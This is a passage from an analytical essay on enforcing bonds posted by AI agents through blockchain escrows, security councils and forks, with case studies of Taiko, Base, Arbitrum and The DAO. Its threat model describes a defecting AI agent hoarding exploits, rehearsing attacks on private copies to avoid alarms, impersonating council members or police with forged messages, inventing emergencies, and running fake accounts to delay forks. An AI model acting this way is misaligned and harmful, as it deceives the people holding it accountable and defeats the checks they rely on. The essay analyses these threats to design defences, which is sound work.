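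The optimistic system can use succinct proofs to settle challenges, provided they come from different software. Buterin argued that forging a result would then require two different kinds of failure. The main system would have to accept a false result (a soundness failure), and the challenge system would have to fail to prove the true one (a completeness failure). He considered this combination much less likely than two soundness failures.

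The proposal predates most of the TEE attacks described above. An attacker with a stolen attestation key needs only one flaw in the succinct proof system to forge a result that becomes final before anyone can challenge it through the optimistic system. A bond rarely has to pay out within minutes, so its designer could require a waiting period even when the TEE and succinct proofs agree.

An attacker trying to block a seizure could disable the TEE, delaying an otherwise immediate result by seven days. If the seizure had to happen within five days, the agent would keep its bond even though the other two systems worked correctly.

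### When a security council helps

A security council that can correct a faulty proof system can also overrule a sound one. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) compares three arrangements, assuming that each council member has an independent 10% chance of being compromised or unavailable. Overruling the proof system takes four of seven members at stage 0 and six of eight at stage 1. At stage 2, in the simple version of the model, the council has no power.

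If the proof system fails with probability P, the stage 1 network fails with probability of about

$$0.0381\,P + 0.0000234$$

The first term is the chance that a proof is faulty and the council can't correct it because at least three members have failed. The second is the chance that six or more members fail and impose a wrong result themselves.

| Chance that the proof system fails | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
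|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.04% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 0.001% |

Under these assumptions, stage 1 is safest when P is between about 0.0024% and 7.1%. That range is wide enough that a council looks attractive for almost any current proof system, but the lower limit depends heavily on the assumption that an agent can compromise each member with probability 10%. If that probability is 30%, the council imposes a wrong result about 1.1% of the time, and the network is safer without it when P is below about 2%.

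Buterin acknowledges that council members aren't independent, because an attacker could coerce or hack them all in the same way. Bybit's signers were exposed to this kind of attack because they all trusted one web page. Buterin recommends that at least three of the eight council members come from outside the organization that runs the network, enough to prevent the other five from acting alone. That rule helps against collusion, but it doesn't protect against a hacked web page if the outsiders use the same page to approve transactions.

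### What Taiko and Base run

Taiko, a layer-2 network that had relied on Intel's SGX, added succinct proofs in November 2024. Taiko (2024) said that SGX proofs could be buggy and that the new proofs would add another level of security. Its contract later required two of four possible proofs. Two of the four came from SGX, running programs based on the clients Geth and Reth, and the other two came from the succinct proof systems SP1 and RISC0. According to L2BEAT, a site that tracks layer-2 networks, one of the two required proofs had to be the Geth proof, and the other could be any of the remaining three. The two SGX proofs were therefore enough, although both depended on the same kind of hardware.

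On 22 June 2026 a thief took about $1.7 million from Taiko. BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) explains that the theft required two mistakes in the SGX setup. Somebody had left a private signing key in a public code repository, and Taiko's contract accepted hardware running in a debugging mode that doesn't protect its memory. Together, these mistakes let the thief register a machine as a trusted prover and sign false results. The theft did not require a new flaw in Intel's chips, and no bonded AI agent was involved.

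Taiko changed its proof rule on 3 August. L2BEAT's *Taiko Alethia* reports that at least one of the two required proofs must now come from SP1 or RISC0, so the contract no longer accepts two SGX proofs. Forging a result through the proofs now requires a flaw in a succinct proof system and a second failure. But four of the five members of Taiko's security council can replace the contracts immediately, which would bypass all four proof systems.

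The change did much less to prevent blocking. Only two approved operators can submit proofs, so an attacker who stopped both from submitting would block new results without breaking any cryptography. After the theft, Taiko posted no new results to Ethereum for seven and a half days. If forfeiting a bond on Ethereum had required a report from Taiko within a week, the bond would not have been forfeited.

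Base, a layer-2 network that grew out of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, uses a TEE and a succinct proof. The system launched on the main network in May 2026, according to The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization*. Base's *Proof System* says that a result supported by either proof becomes final after seven days unless somebody disproves it. If both proofs support it, the wait is one day. Normally only the TEE proof is present, so someone who stole a TEE signing key could make a false result final if nobody challenged it within the week.

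Anyone can challenge the TEE operator with a succinct proof, and a successful challenger takes the operator's bond. This is a working example of automated forfeiture in which one substrate checks another. The scheme needs only one honest challenger, and Base runs one itself. A defector would also have to block every challenger for seven days or find a flaw in the succinct proof system.

Base and Taiko still share a possible source of failure because Base's succinct proofs come from SP1, which Taiko also accepts. L2BEAT lists four more networks that use one of the same verifying contracts. Succinct's *Base Adds ZK Proofs to Base Azul with SP1* calls SP1 "critical infrastructure", which is the developer's advertising but also describes the danger well. A flaw in SP1 would give attackers half of what they needed on several networks at once.

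Many networks have not reached even this level. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls for rethink of Ethereum layer 2s* reports Buterin's complaint that too many large layer-2 networks still depend on small groups of key holders to control their bridges.

### One attacker searching every implementation

Diversity gives less protection against a capable agent, even when the implementations share no code, because the agent's skill is a common cause of failure. Suppose a designer thinks an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each of three enforcers, and so expects a two-of-three vote to fail 2.8% of the time. The 10% may be an average over agents of very different ability. If one agent in ten can break each enforcer with probability 80%, and the rest with probability 2.2%, the average is still 10%, but the vote fails about 9.1% of the time, almost as often as a single enforcer.

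This is Eckhardt and Lee's result applied to attackers instead of inputs. Uncertainty about an agent's ability therefore reduces the value of redundancy. Three enforcers that have each survived attacks by ordinary criminals may all be vulnerable to the first agent able to break one of them.

An attacker also chooses inputs deliberately. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two cases defeated eight programs, a rate of one in 500,000 random inputs. That rate might be acceptable for accidents, but an agent with copies of the programs could search for such a case privately and submit it when it defects. If no single input defeats enough of the programs, the agent may still be able to use a different exploit against each.

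AI-written code could make implementations more alike. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing programs, and that people have started experimenting with producing many versions from one specification. Versions produced by the same model may share a misunderstanding even if every line of their code differs.

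There is little direct evidence about shared faults in AI-written clients or contracts, but related experiments are a reason for caution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The models weren't writing enforcement software in these tests, so the 60% figure can't be used directly in the two-of-three calculation.

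Models that write code sometimes tell the user to install software packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues (2025) reran prompts that had produced such packages ten times, and 43% of the invented names reappeared every time. Asking the same model again is therefore a poor way to obtain an independent version. An attacker could also publish a malicious package under a frequently invented name and wait for several teams to install it.

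Clients may share more flaws because of how they are reviewed than because of how they are written. Even if teams write their clients by hand, using the same AI model to look for bugs makes the clients less independent, because the model may miss the same flaw in each. Using different models and conventional testing tools would help, as would having reviewers work from the specification without seeing other teams' results. People also make shared mistakes. On Holesky, three Ethereum clients had the same wrong address.

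### Holding two exploits at once

The main reply to this pessimism is that an attacker who needs two flaws must have both at once, and defenders may fix one before the attacker finds the other. Diversity then gives defenders more time, which helps only if someone uses it to find and fix flaws.

The table gives the agent's chance of success during the bond's term, assuming defenders fix each flaw an average of two months after the agent finds it. The agent searches two substrates at the same time, starts with no exploits and attacks as soon as it has what it needs. The calculation treats discoveries and fixes as random events at constant rates.

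| Average time to find a flaw in one substrate | Flaws needed | One-month bond | One-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | One | 15% | 86% |
| Six months | Two | 2% | 47% |
| One month | One | 63% | Above 99.9% |
| One month | Two | 36% | Above 99.9% |

The second substrate helps most with short bonds and slow attackers. An agent that takes six months to find a flaw can exploit both substrates at once only about 6% of the time in the long run, but over a year it has many chances to do so and needs only one. If it finds a flaw every month, the second substrate makes almost no difference to a one-year bond. Renewing the bond every month wouldn't solve this, because the agent could keep its exploits from one term to the next.

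Faster repairs would lower these figures. But nobody can repair a flaw they don't know about, so the two-month average is optimistic for an exploit that the agent never uses or mentions.

Diversity makes using an exploit too early risky. If the agent forges a succinct proof while the TEE still gives the true answer, the disagreement alerts the defenders and may lead them to the flaw. The agent can avoid this by rehearsing on private copies, but a copy won't show whether the real operators have extra monitoring or have changed their hardware. An alarm also helps only if it reaches someone who investigates. Before the KelpDAO theft, LayerZero's software classified the warning as an ordinary outage.

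The best substrates to combine are those that require different kinds of attack. An agent may use one set of techniques to search five clients for flaws, but it would need mathematics to defeat a succinct proof, physical access to defeat a sealed signing device, and deception to defeat an offline human witness. Success against one of these helps less against the others. But an administrator with access to both the proof system's upgrade key and the signing device could give the agent control of two of the three.

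### Checking one compiler with another

Diverse double-compiling, David A. Wheeler's test for malicious code hidden in a compiler, requires less independence than voting among implementations. The second compiler can be slow, old and full of unrelated bugs, as long as it compiles the suspect compiler's source correctly and doesn't contain the same malicious code. If a bug does affect the result, the final files will usually differ, so the test raises a false alarm rather than passing a compromised compiler.

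Wheeler demonstrated the test in his 2009 dissertation. He used Intel's compiler to check GCC, a large, complex and widely used free compiler, and found that the final files matched. He also tried the test on a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate trap, and the mismatch exposed it. These results show that the method can work on real software, but it can't detect malicious code in the source, so the match doesn't rule out such code in GCC's.

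Defenders can choose the second compiler after the attacker has acted, for example by taking one from an old archive or writing a new one. The attacker would have had to guess which compiler they would choose and corrupt it beforehand. If defenders use several second compilers, the attacker would need to have corrupted all of them.

A customer could apply the same principle to a bond by secretly choosing at random who checks a result. Suppose ten services can check it and an agent controls two of them. A single check fails to expose a false result 20% of the time, while two checks by different services both fail about 2% of the time. The agent could respond by compromising the customer's computer, which chooses the services and displays their answers.

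### What diversity costs

N independently written versions cost about N times as much as one. AI has reduced the cost of writing them, but somebody still has to review, update and operate each one. Every rule change has to be implemented in each version, and each implementation is another chance to introduce a bug.

Combining the results of different implementations adds complexity. *Native proof verification*, a post on a research forum for Ethereum developers, reports that Taiko's proof system has six contracts in three tiers, each maintained and upgraded independently. One of the contracts is a dispatcher that passes proofs to the others, and a flaw in it could undo the benefit of having several proof systems.

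The upgrade that introduced Base's second proof system also reduced client diversity by ending support for every client except Base's own, according to Base's *Overview*. Maintaining one client takes less work and makes upgrades simpler. But if a bug in that client's rules also affects the program inside the TEE and the one behind the succinct proof, both substrates will certify the same wrong result.

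Different enforcers also sometimes disagree, even without an attack. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two control programs gave different results, and an Airbus flap control that disconnected itself and left the crew to use backup procedures. Those systems had a safe state, but an escrow has no equally obvious one, because freezing the collateral until the enforcers agree hurts an honest agent if the alarm is false and a customer if the agent has defected. The contract must specify in advance who gets the money if they never agree.

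## Forfeiture by default and recovery by people

An escrow contract has to pay someone even when no report reaches it. Under a return default, as in the sensor escrow and Ethereum's slashing rules, the agent keeps its bond unless somebody proves a failure in time. Under a forfeit default, the agent loses its bond unless somebody certifies good service by a deadline.

### One bond under two defaults

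In the sensor escrow, a defector trying to keep its bond would have to block a report if the bond is returned by default, or forge one if the bond is forfeited by default. The table compares what happens to the bonds of a defector and an honest agent when there is an outage, a bribe or a forgery.

| Event | Return default | Forfeit default |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle stays offline past the deadline | A defector keeps the bond, and so does an honest agent | A defector loses the bond, and so does an honest agent |
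| A defector bribes the oracle's operator | The operator stays silent and the defector keeps the bond | The operator signs a false certificate and the defector keeps the bond |
| Someone forges a message from the oracle | A dishonest customer takes an honest agent's bond | A defector gets its bond back |

A bribe works under both defaults but probably costs more under the forfeit default, because the operator has to sign a false certificate instead of just staying silent. An operator can blame silence on an outage, but a false certificate gives the customer evidence to compare with its own sensor records. If the operator has also posted a bond, it can lose the bond because of that evidence.

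The benefit of changing the default depends on how much harder forging is than blocking. In the earlier $10 million example, with a $200,000 attack that worked nine times in ten, the bond could deter gains of only up to $1.15 million. If blocking a report is that easy but forging a certificate works one time in ten, the forfeit default raises the limit to about $8.75 million. Changing the default doesn't help if a single intruder controls the oracle's server and key, because forging is then as easy as blocking, and it doesn't protect against a stolen upgrade key.

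The forfeit default gives the customer a reason to attack, since the customer collects the bond if an honest agent's certificate never arrives. Destroying forfeited bonds would remove that motive, but it would leave real victims without compensation.

### What honest agents pay

If an honest agent renews a 10 ETH bond every month and its certificate fails to arrive in one month out of a hundred, it loses an average of 1.2 ETH a year. That is more than twice the 0.5 ETH annual cost of locking up the money at 5% interest. The agent has to recover this by charging its customers higher fees.

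A longer period for submitting certificates reduces these losses, but the right length depends on the blockchain. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while other chains have had repeated ones. If an honest agent had to submit its certificate through Taiko within one week or forfeit its bond by default, it would have lost the bond when Taiko stopped for seven and a half days.

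Certifiers can also extort honest agents. If one operator's signature is the only way to recover 10 ETH, the operator can demand nearly 10 ETH for it, and the agent does better by paying than by refusing. The operator doesn't have to forge anything, only withhold the signature, and can blame the delay on a technical problem.

Having several certifiers weakens this threat. If any one of five can release the bond, no single certifier can extort an agent by withholding release, but a defector needs to corrupt only one of them. With an independent 10% chance of corrupting each, it would succeed 41% of the time. Requiring three of the five to approve release lowers that to 0.9%, and three certifiers would then have to collude to extort an honest agent.

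A certifier cannot help much when someone promises not to do something, such as copy a customer's files, because it can certify only that it saw no sign of a breach.

### Existing systems with a forfeit default

Filecoin, a blockchain on which people rent out storage space, comes close to a forfeit default. Storage providers lock up collateral and must prove every day that they still hold their customers' data. A provider that stops submitting proofs pays a daily fee, and after 42 days the network ends the commitment and charges a further penalty. Short outages therefore cost little. Nobody can extort a provider by withholding a certificate, because the provider generates the proof itself and the blockchain checks it. This depends on a computer being able to prove that the data is stored, and most of an AI agent's duties can't be proved that way.

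Building contracts often let the client hold back a few percent of the price until an architect or engineer certifies the work. If no certificate is issued, the client keeps the money by default, but the builder can go to court to try to recover it.

Under United States law on surface coal mining, a mining company's bond stays locked until the regulator either inspects the restored land and releases the bond or takes separate action to forfeit it. In an escrow built this way, an agent couldn't recover its bond by causing an outage, and an honest agent would lose time instead of money during one. Someone would still have to settle the case eventually, and an agent with money stuck in escrow might pay a bribe to free it.

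A designer could combine this with Filecoin's gradual charges. If a bond shrank by 2% of its original value for each day without a certificate, an honest agent would lose 15% of its bond in a stoppage as long as Taiko's, while a defector that never obtained a certificate would lose the whole bond in 50 days.

### The DAO fork

Neither default protects a bond from validators who control the chain, because they can leave out a true report or include a false certificate. Any remedy then has to come from people who agree to change the software or abandon the chain.

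Ethereum's users did this in 2016, after a theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by a contract. On 17 June an attacker used a re-entrancy flaw to move about 3.6 million ETH, worth roughly $50 million, into an offshoot of the fund, where the fund's rules locked it for several weeks.

Developers first proposed that miners refuse any transaction involving the money. Researchers then found that attackers could use this rule to make miners do large amounts of unpaid work, so the developers dropped the proposal. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, new client software moved the fund's money to a contract from which investors could withdraw their shares.

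Nobody had formal authority to decide this. Developers wrote the change, and miners, exchanges and users chose whether to adopt it. An informal vote weighted by ETH holdings was about 87% in favour, but holders of only around 5% of all ETH took part. Opponents kept the original chain running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the stolen coins.

The rescue recovered nearly everything on the main chain because the money couldn't be withdrawn in the meantime. The fund's size probably mattered too, since The DAO held about 14% of all ETH. The later Parity loss involved about half a percent, and Ethereum's users declined to reverse it. Two cases aren't enough to establish a threshold, but a single agent's $10 million bond would be a far smaller share than either.

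### Slashing by agreed fork

Buterin and other Ethereum researchers have proposed a similar remedy for a captured majority of validators. If the majority censors transactions, honest validators build their own chain from a block before the censorship began, and users agree to follow it. The attackers don't vote on the new chain, so Ethereum's existing penalty for inactive validators gradually destroys their stake there. If they vote on both chains to avoid this penalty, honest validators can use the conflicting votes to slash them.

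Nobody has had to try this on Ethereum. If the attackers held 51% of the stake, they would have to lose about 52% of it before the honest validators held two thirds of what remained and could finalize blocks. At the current rate, that would take about three weeks. A new client release could delete the attackers' stake immediately, but then people would have to agree on a list of offenders as well as on which chain to follow.

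People also have to agree that censorship occurred. A node that was online can detect that valid transactions kept waiting while blocks had room for them, but the operator of a node that was offline has to rely on other people's reports.

Even a successful fork might come too late to settle a bond correctly. Ethereum's blocks carry the current time, so building from an earlier block doesn't normally reopen a missed deadline. If users take ten days to agree on a fork and the escrow allows seven days for claims, a defector can withdraw its bond on the new chain. If the escrow instead forfeits bonds by default, honest agents whose certificates the majority censored would lose theirs. An escrow meant to survive a fork needs a claims period longer than the time people take to organize the fork.

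Smaller chains can act faster because fewer people have to agree. After a $74 million theft from the Tectonic application on 30 August 2026, validators on Cronos, a chain backed by the exchange Crypto.com, discarded 11,000 blocks (Daodu 2026, *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*). That erased nearly two hours of everyone's transactions, and it would have erased any bond seizure made in that time.

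### Arbitrum's emergency council

Arbitrum, a layer-2 network, has a Security Council of 12 people, any nine of whom can replace its core contracts immediately. The council used this power after the KelpDAO theft, when some of the proceeds were on Arbitrum.

The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council moved 30,766 ETH to a holding address. The council upgraded the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, adding a function that could send a message in someone else's name. It then sent a message in the thief's name to transfer the ETH, and restored the original contract. The council did all of this in a single step, so nobody else could use the function.

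*rsETH LayerZero OFT Exploit* (2026) dates the freeze to 58 hours after the theft. The freeze captured 40.6% of the ETH that the thieves had obtained with the stolen tokens. The council could not reach the other 44,935 ETH.

The council acted much faster after thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026. UA.News' *Where Did Binance's $6.3 Billion Go* (2026) dates the first suspicious transfers to about 20:05 UTC on 29 October. According to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*, the council moved the stolen assets on Arbitrum to a holding address at 00:08 UTC, about four hours later. The council had used the method before, which presumably helped.

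| Case | Who decided | Time from theft to action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Developers, miners, exchanges and users | 33 days | About 3.6 million ETH recovered on the main chain |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | Arbitrum's Security Council | 58 hours | 30,766 ETH frozen |
| Binance, October 2026 | Arbitrum's Security Council | 4 hours | 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB (Arbitrum's own currency) frozen |

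The council can be slow when no theft is under way. In May 2026 it repaired a flaw in the contracts that carry out Arbitrum's votes. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) notice of 24 May shows that the repair took about 66 hours from the first warning, though the foundation says no funds were at risk.

### Frozen in hours, returned in weeks

Freezing money doesn't compensate anyone. Arbitrum's council left ARB holders to vote on releasing the funds, and on 5 November Binance asked for its assets back. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) lists the stages as a week of discussion, a week of preliminary voting, two weeks of binding voting and about 18 days of waiting. Binance expected the process to take 49 days or longer. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the binding vote reached quorum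 on 2 December, two days before it was due to close, with 160.6 million ARB in favour.

Courts can lengthen the wait. Coin Insider reports that an Abu Dhabi court named the Arbitrum Foundation in an injunction over the stolen assets on 18 November. Families who hold $877 million in unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea made a competing claim to the KelpDAO money, arguing that the ETH was now North Korean property. Coin-Turk's *Arbitrum DAO, mahkeme kararıyla 71 milyon dolarlık ETH’yi Aave’ye taşıyacak* reports that New York judge Margaret Garnett let Arbitrum's voters transfer the ETH to Aave, which was organizing a recovery plan, on condition that Aave hand it over if the families win. A defector's other creditors could make similar claims on a frozen bond.

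A customer with a small bond would struggle to use this process. According to 品傳媒, a binding proposal needs the backing of at least a million ARB. Binance also promised to cover any legal costs, without limit, for the foundation, the council's members and Arbitrum's developers. A customer owed 10 ETH couldn't credibly make that promise. An honest agent whose bond the council froze by mistake would face the same obstacles.

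### How much to ask of a community

In a 2023 essay, *Don't overload Ethereum's consensus*, Buterin warned against designing applications that count on Ethereum's users to rescue them. He worried that if a service relied on Ethereum forking whenever the service failed or its validators lied, users would be drawn into disputes about facts outside Ethereum, and a sufficiently bitter dispute could split the chain. He had no fundamental objection to validators risking their stake on additional services if the services' security didn't depend on such a fork.

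This is a strong argument against forking the chain over an agent's bond. An escrow that asked validators to certify whether agents had kept their promises might need users to overrule a corrupt majority in thousands of commercial disputes. If users stepped in only for large bonds, small customers would have no protection. Forgiving validators' penalties after a bug in the majority client raises a similar problem, because someone has to decide who is big enough to rescue.

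The case for emergency powers is that without them the thieves would probably have kept the 30,766 ETH. Councils also avoid much of what worried Buterin. Arbitrum's freeze did not require a fork of Ethereum. Ethereum's validators processed a transaction that Arbitrum's contracts allowed. The risk falls on people who use Arbitrum, and they can find out in advance who sits on its council.

But those people do face a serious risk. One reply to the foundation's notice on the KelpDAO freeze praised the council for acting within a narrow scope. Another, by Robby Greenfield, said that the power to upgrade contracts is effectively unlimited and that nothing prevents the council from impersonating other users in future. Greenfield is right about the power, although the council used it narrowly. At the time of the freeze, commenters also complained that no published criteria governed when the council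 could act.

The council is a threshold scheme, so an attacker who controls nine members can take any bond on Arbitrum. Four members can block a rescue by refusing to sign or by being unreachable. An attacker with an independent 10% chance of disabling each member has a 2.6% chance of disabling at least four. A safer council for bonds could delay a payment but not redirect it, and the delay would expire unless a wider vote extended it. An attacker who captured that council could hold up a seizure for a while but couldn't steal the bond.

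### Acting before the collateral leaves

Thieves can move money much faster than people can meet to stop them. In the KelpDAO case, the attacker had borrowed about 52,440 ETH against the stolen tokens within nine minutes. KelpDAO stopped the second forged transfer with just over three minutes to spare. The council succeeded after 58 hours only because the attacker had left ETH on Arbitrum. A defector that knew about the council would move its money at once.

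A bond starts out inside a contract, so its designer can decide how long people have to respond. A seven-day delay before any release would have covered the council's responses of four, 58 and 66 hours, but not the 33 days that Ethereum's users needed in 2016. Ethereum's 27-hour wait for validators would have covered only the four-hour response. A delay helps only if somebody notices the problem and the attacker can't remove the delay.

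If the bond is in a currency with an issuer, the customer has a second chance to recover the money after it leaves escrow, because the issuer can freeze it. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that most of the money left Binance in about 20 minutes, but that companies which issue dollar-pegged currencies then froze about $2.67 billion. The attacker still held about $2.4 billion in ETH and bitcoin, which no company can freeze. However, a bond in a currency with an issuer also makes the agent's money depend on the issuer's judgement. The customer may still need a judge, because some issuers and exchanges release frozen funds only on a formal court order, according to The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

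### Trusting messages during an attack

People who meet online to stop an attack may be talking to the attacker. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of senior colleagues. A capable agent could use the same method on council members, or break into their accounts and read their plans.

An agent could also invent an emergency. For the KelpDAO freeze, Arbitrum's contributors prepared the transaction and the council checked it before signing. An agent posing as one of those contributors could send the council an urgent "repair" that releases the agent's own bond. Bybit's signers approved a false transaction during routine work, and council members who believe that money is disappearing have even less time to check. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that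 law enforcement supplied information about the thief's identity. An agent might forge a similar message from the police to persuade a council to freeze an honest rival's bond.

Public debate over a fork is easier to manipulate, because an agent can run thousands of accounts that argue for delay. Weighting votes by holdings keeps fake accounts from counting, but it favours rich voters, and few holders voted in 2016.

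Council members can prepare by exchanging keys in person, agreeing on a second means of contact and rehearsing with their usual channel switched off. They can also decode each transaction on separate machines with different software. These checks may take hours when members live in different time zones, so the escrow's release delay has to allow time for both the checks and the decision.
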